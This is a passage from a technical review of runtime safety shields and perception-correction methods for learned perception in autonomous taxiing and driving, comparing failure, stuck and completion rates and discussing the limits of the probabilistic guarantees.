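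The intervals contain the true report probabilities with a chosen probability over the labelled data. If they do, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that an allowed action keeps the system safe when the state is known. In the test models γ is 1, so perception is the only source of failures. With β = 0.95, the bound for 20 steps is 36%. A bound of 99% over the same 20 steps would require β = 0.9995.

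The intervals describe each true state separately, so the guarantee still holds when the shield changes which states the aircraft visits. But a change in lighting may break it, because in Watson and colleagues' data TaxiNet is so much less accurate in the dark that a narrow interval around its average accuracy contains neither its accuracy on bright images nor its accuracy on dark ones.

The table shows results for 20-step runs on the taxiing problem, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The first four rows use error data from real taxiing images. The last two use the simulated robot from the conformal study, so they are a separate comparison.

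| Error data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing images | Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing images | One belief, without intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing images | 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Taxiing images | Bounds on all beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Simulated robot | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Simulated robot | Bounds on all beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |

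The full method offers the best compromise here, but it still fails in a quarter of the runs. That figure is probably too low, because Scarbro and Mangal picked the best of nine values of β using the same 200 runs per value that produced it. The shield failed in 25.5% of runs at β = 0.90 and in 34% at the stricter 0.95. More caution should not cause more failures, so chance probably explains part of the difference. With 200 runs, the difference of one percentage point between the full method and the sampled beliefs is too small to distinguish from chance.

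Computation limits the method to small problems. It worked on the taxiing problem, with 16 states, and on a grid with 50, but not on models with 82 or 344 states. Sampling beliefs is much faster and worked on all four, but it doesn't provide the guarantee because the sample can miss the worst belief.

### When the shield allows nothing

The stuck runs are the main objection to cautious shields, because a shield can always reduce failures by blocking every action. For comparison, Scarbro and Mangal also tested an older kind of shield, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the reports, however improbable. On the taxiing problem, this shield blocked almost every run from the first step. In another test, a vehicle had to avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, but it couldn't directly observe whether it had any fuel left. With the shield that used sampled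 beliefs, there were no failures because every run got stuck. With the simple shield that used only the latest report, the vehicle completed about 97% of runs.

A shield can always allow at least one action if it compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Earlier probabilistic shields worked this way. Scarbro and colleagues reject this rule because even the safest action may be very dangerous, so the rule doesn't bound the risk over a whole run.

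Another remedy is to treat a stuck state as an alarm and call a backup. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking a new reading, stopping or alerting a person, but they don't study how to choose among these. Here too, the switch is sound only if the backup can keep the system safe starting from every state that the shield treats as possible. Stopping may be enough for a taxiing aircraft, but not for one in flight. None of these shields checks that its backup meets this condition.

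How often the backup fails can reverse the ranking in the table. If it fails in one stuck run out of ten, total failures on the simulated robot are 21% with the conformal shield and 37% with the bounds on all beliefs. The conformal shield has fewer total failures as long as the backup fails in fewer than about half of the stuck runs. But the shield calls the backup in 85.5% of runs, and an airline is unlikely to use an automatic taxiing system that needs a pilot that often.

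### Correcting the estimate instead of blocking the action

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) avoids stuck states by changing the controller's input. The method estimates which true states could have produced each network output and passes the riskiest one to the controller. If the camera reports a gap of 50 m and the true gap could be anything from 38 to 55 m, the controller acts as though it were 38 m. The ordinary controller remains in use and always has a state to act on.

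A Bayesian neural network produces the set of possible states. Its weights are random, so repeated queries with the same input give different answers. Miao and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They measure risk by the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and from the edge of its lane, and by its heading error.

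The proof that the corrected system stays safe relies on two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The first condition doesn't hold, since the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time on test data. The second is plausible for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 38 m also stops for one at 55 m. It fails for steering. If the car could be near either edge of the lane and the method picks the left edge, the controller steers right, which is wrong if the car is actually near the right edge.

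The experiments cover 54 simulated scenarios of a car following another vehicle, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. That is a small loss of performance compared with the stuck runs above, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

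Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that missed the true state. The results also depended heavily on the controller. Out of 15 bad-weather scenarios per controller, the correction rescued 6 with the first, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third, although the perception networks and the correction were the same. Some controllers may have steered the car into states where the sets were less reliable, or the controllers may have differed in how well they tolerated the remaining errors. Unlike a stuck shield, which shows that something is wrong, the correction gives no sign when a set misses the true state, and the controller acts on a wrong estimate as it would have without the correction.
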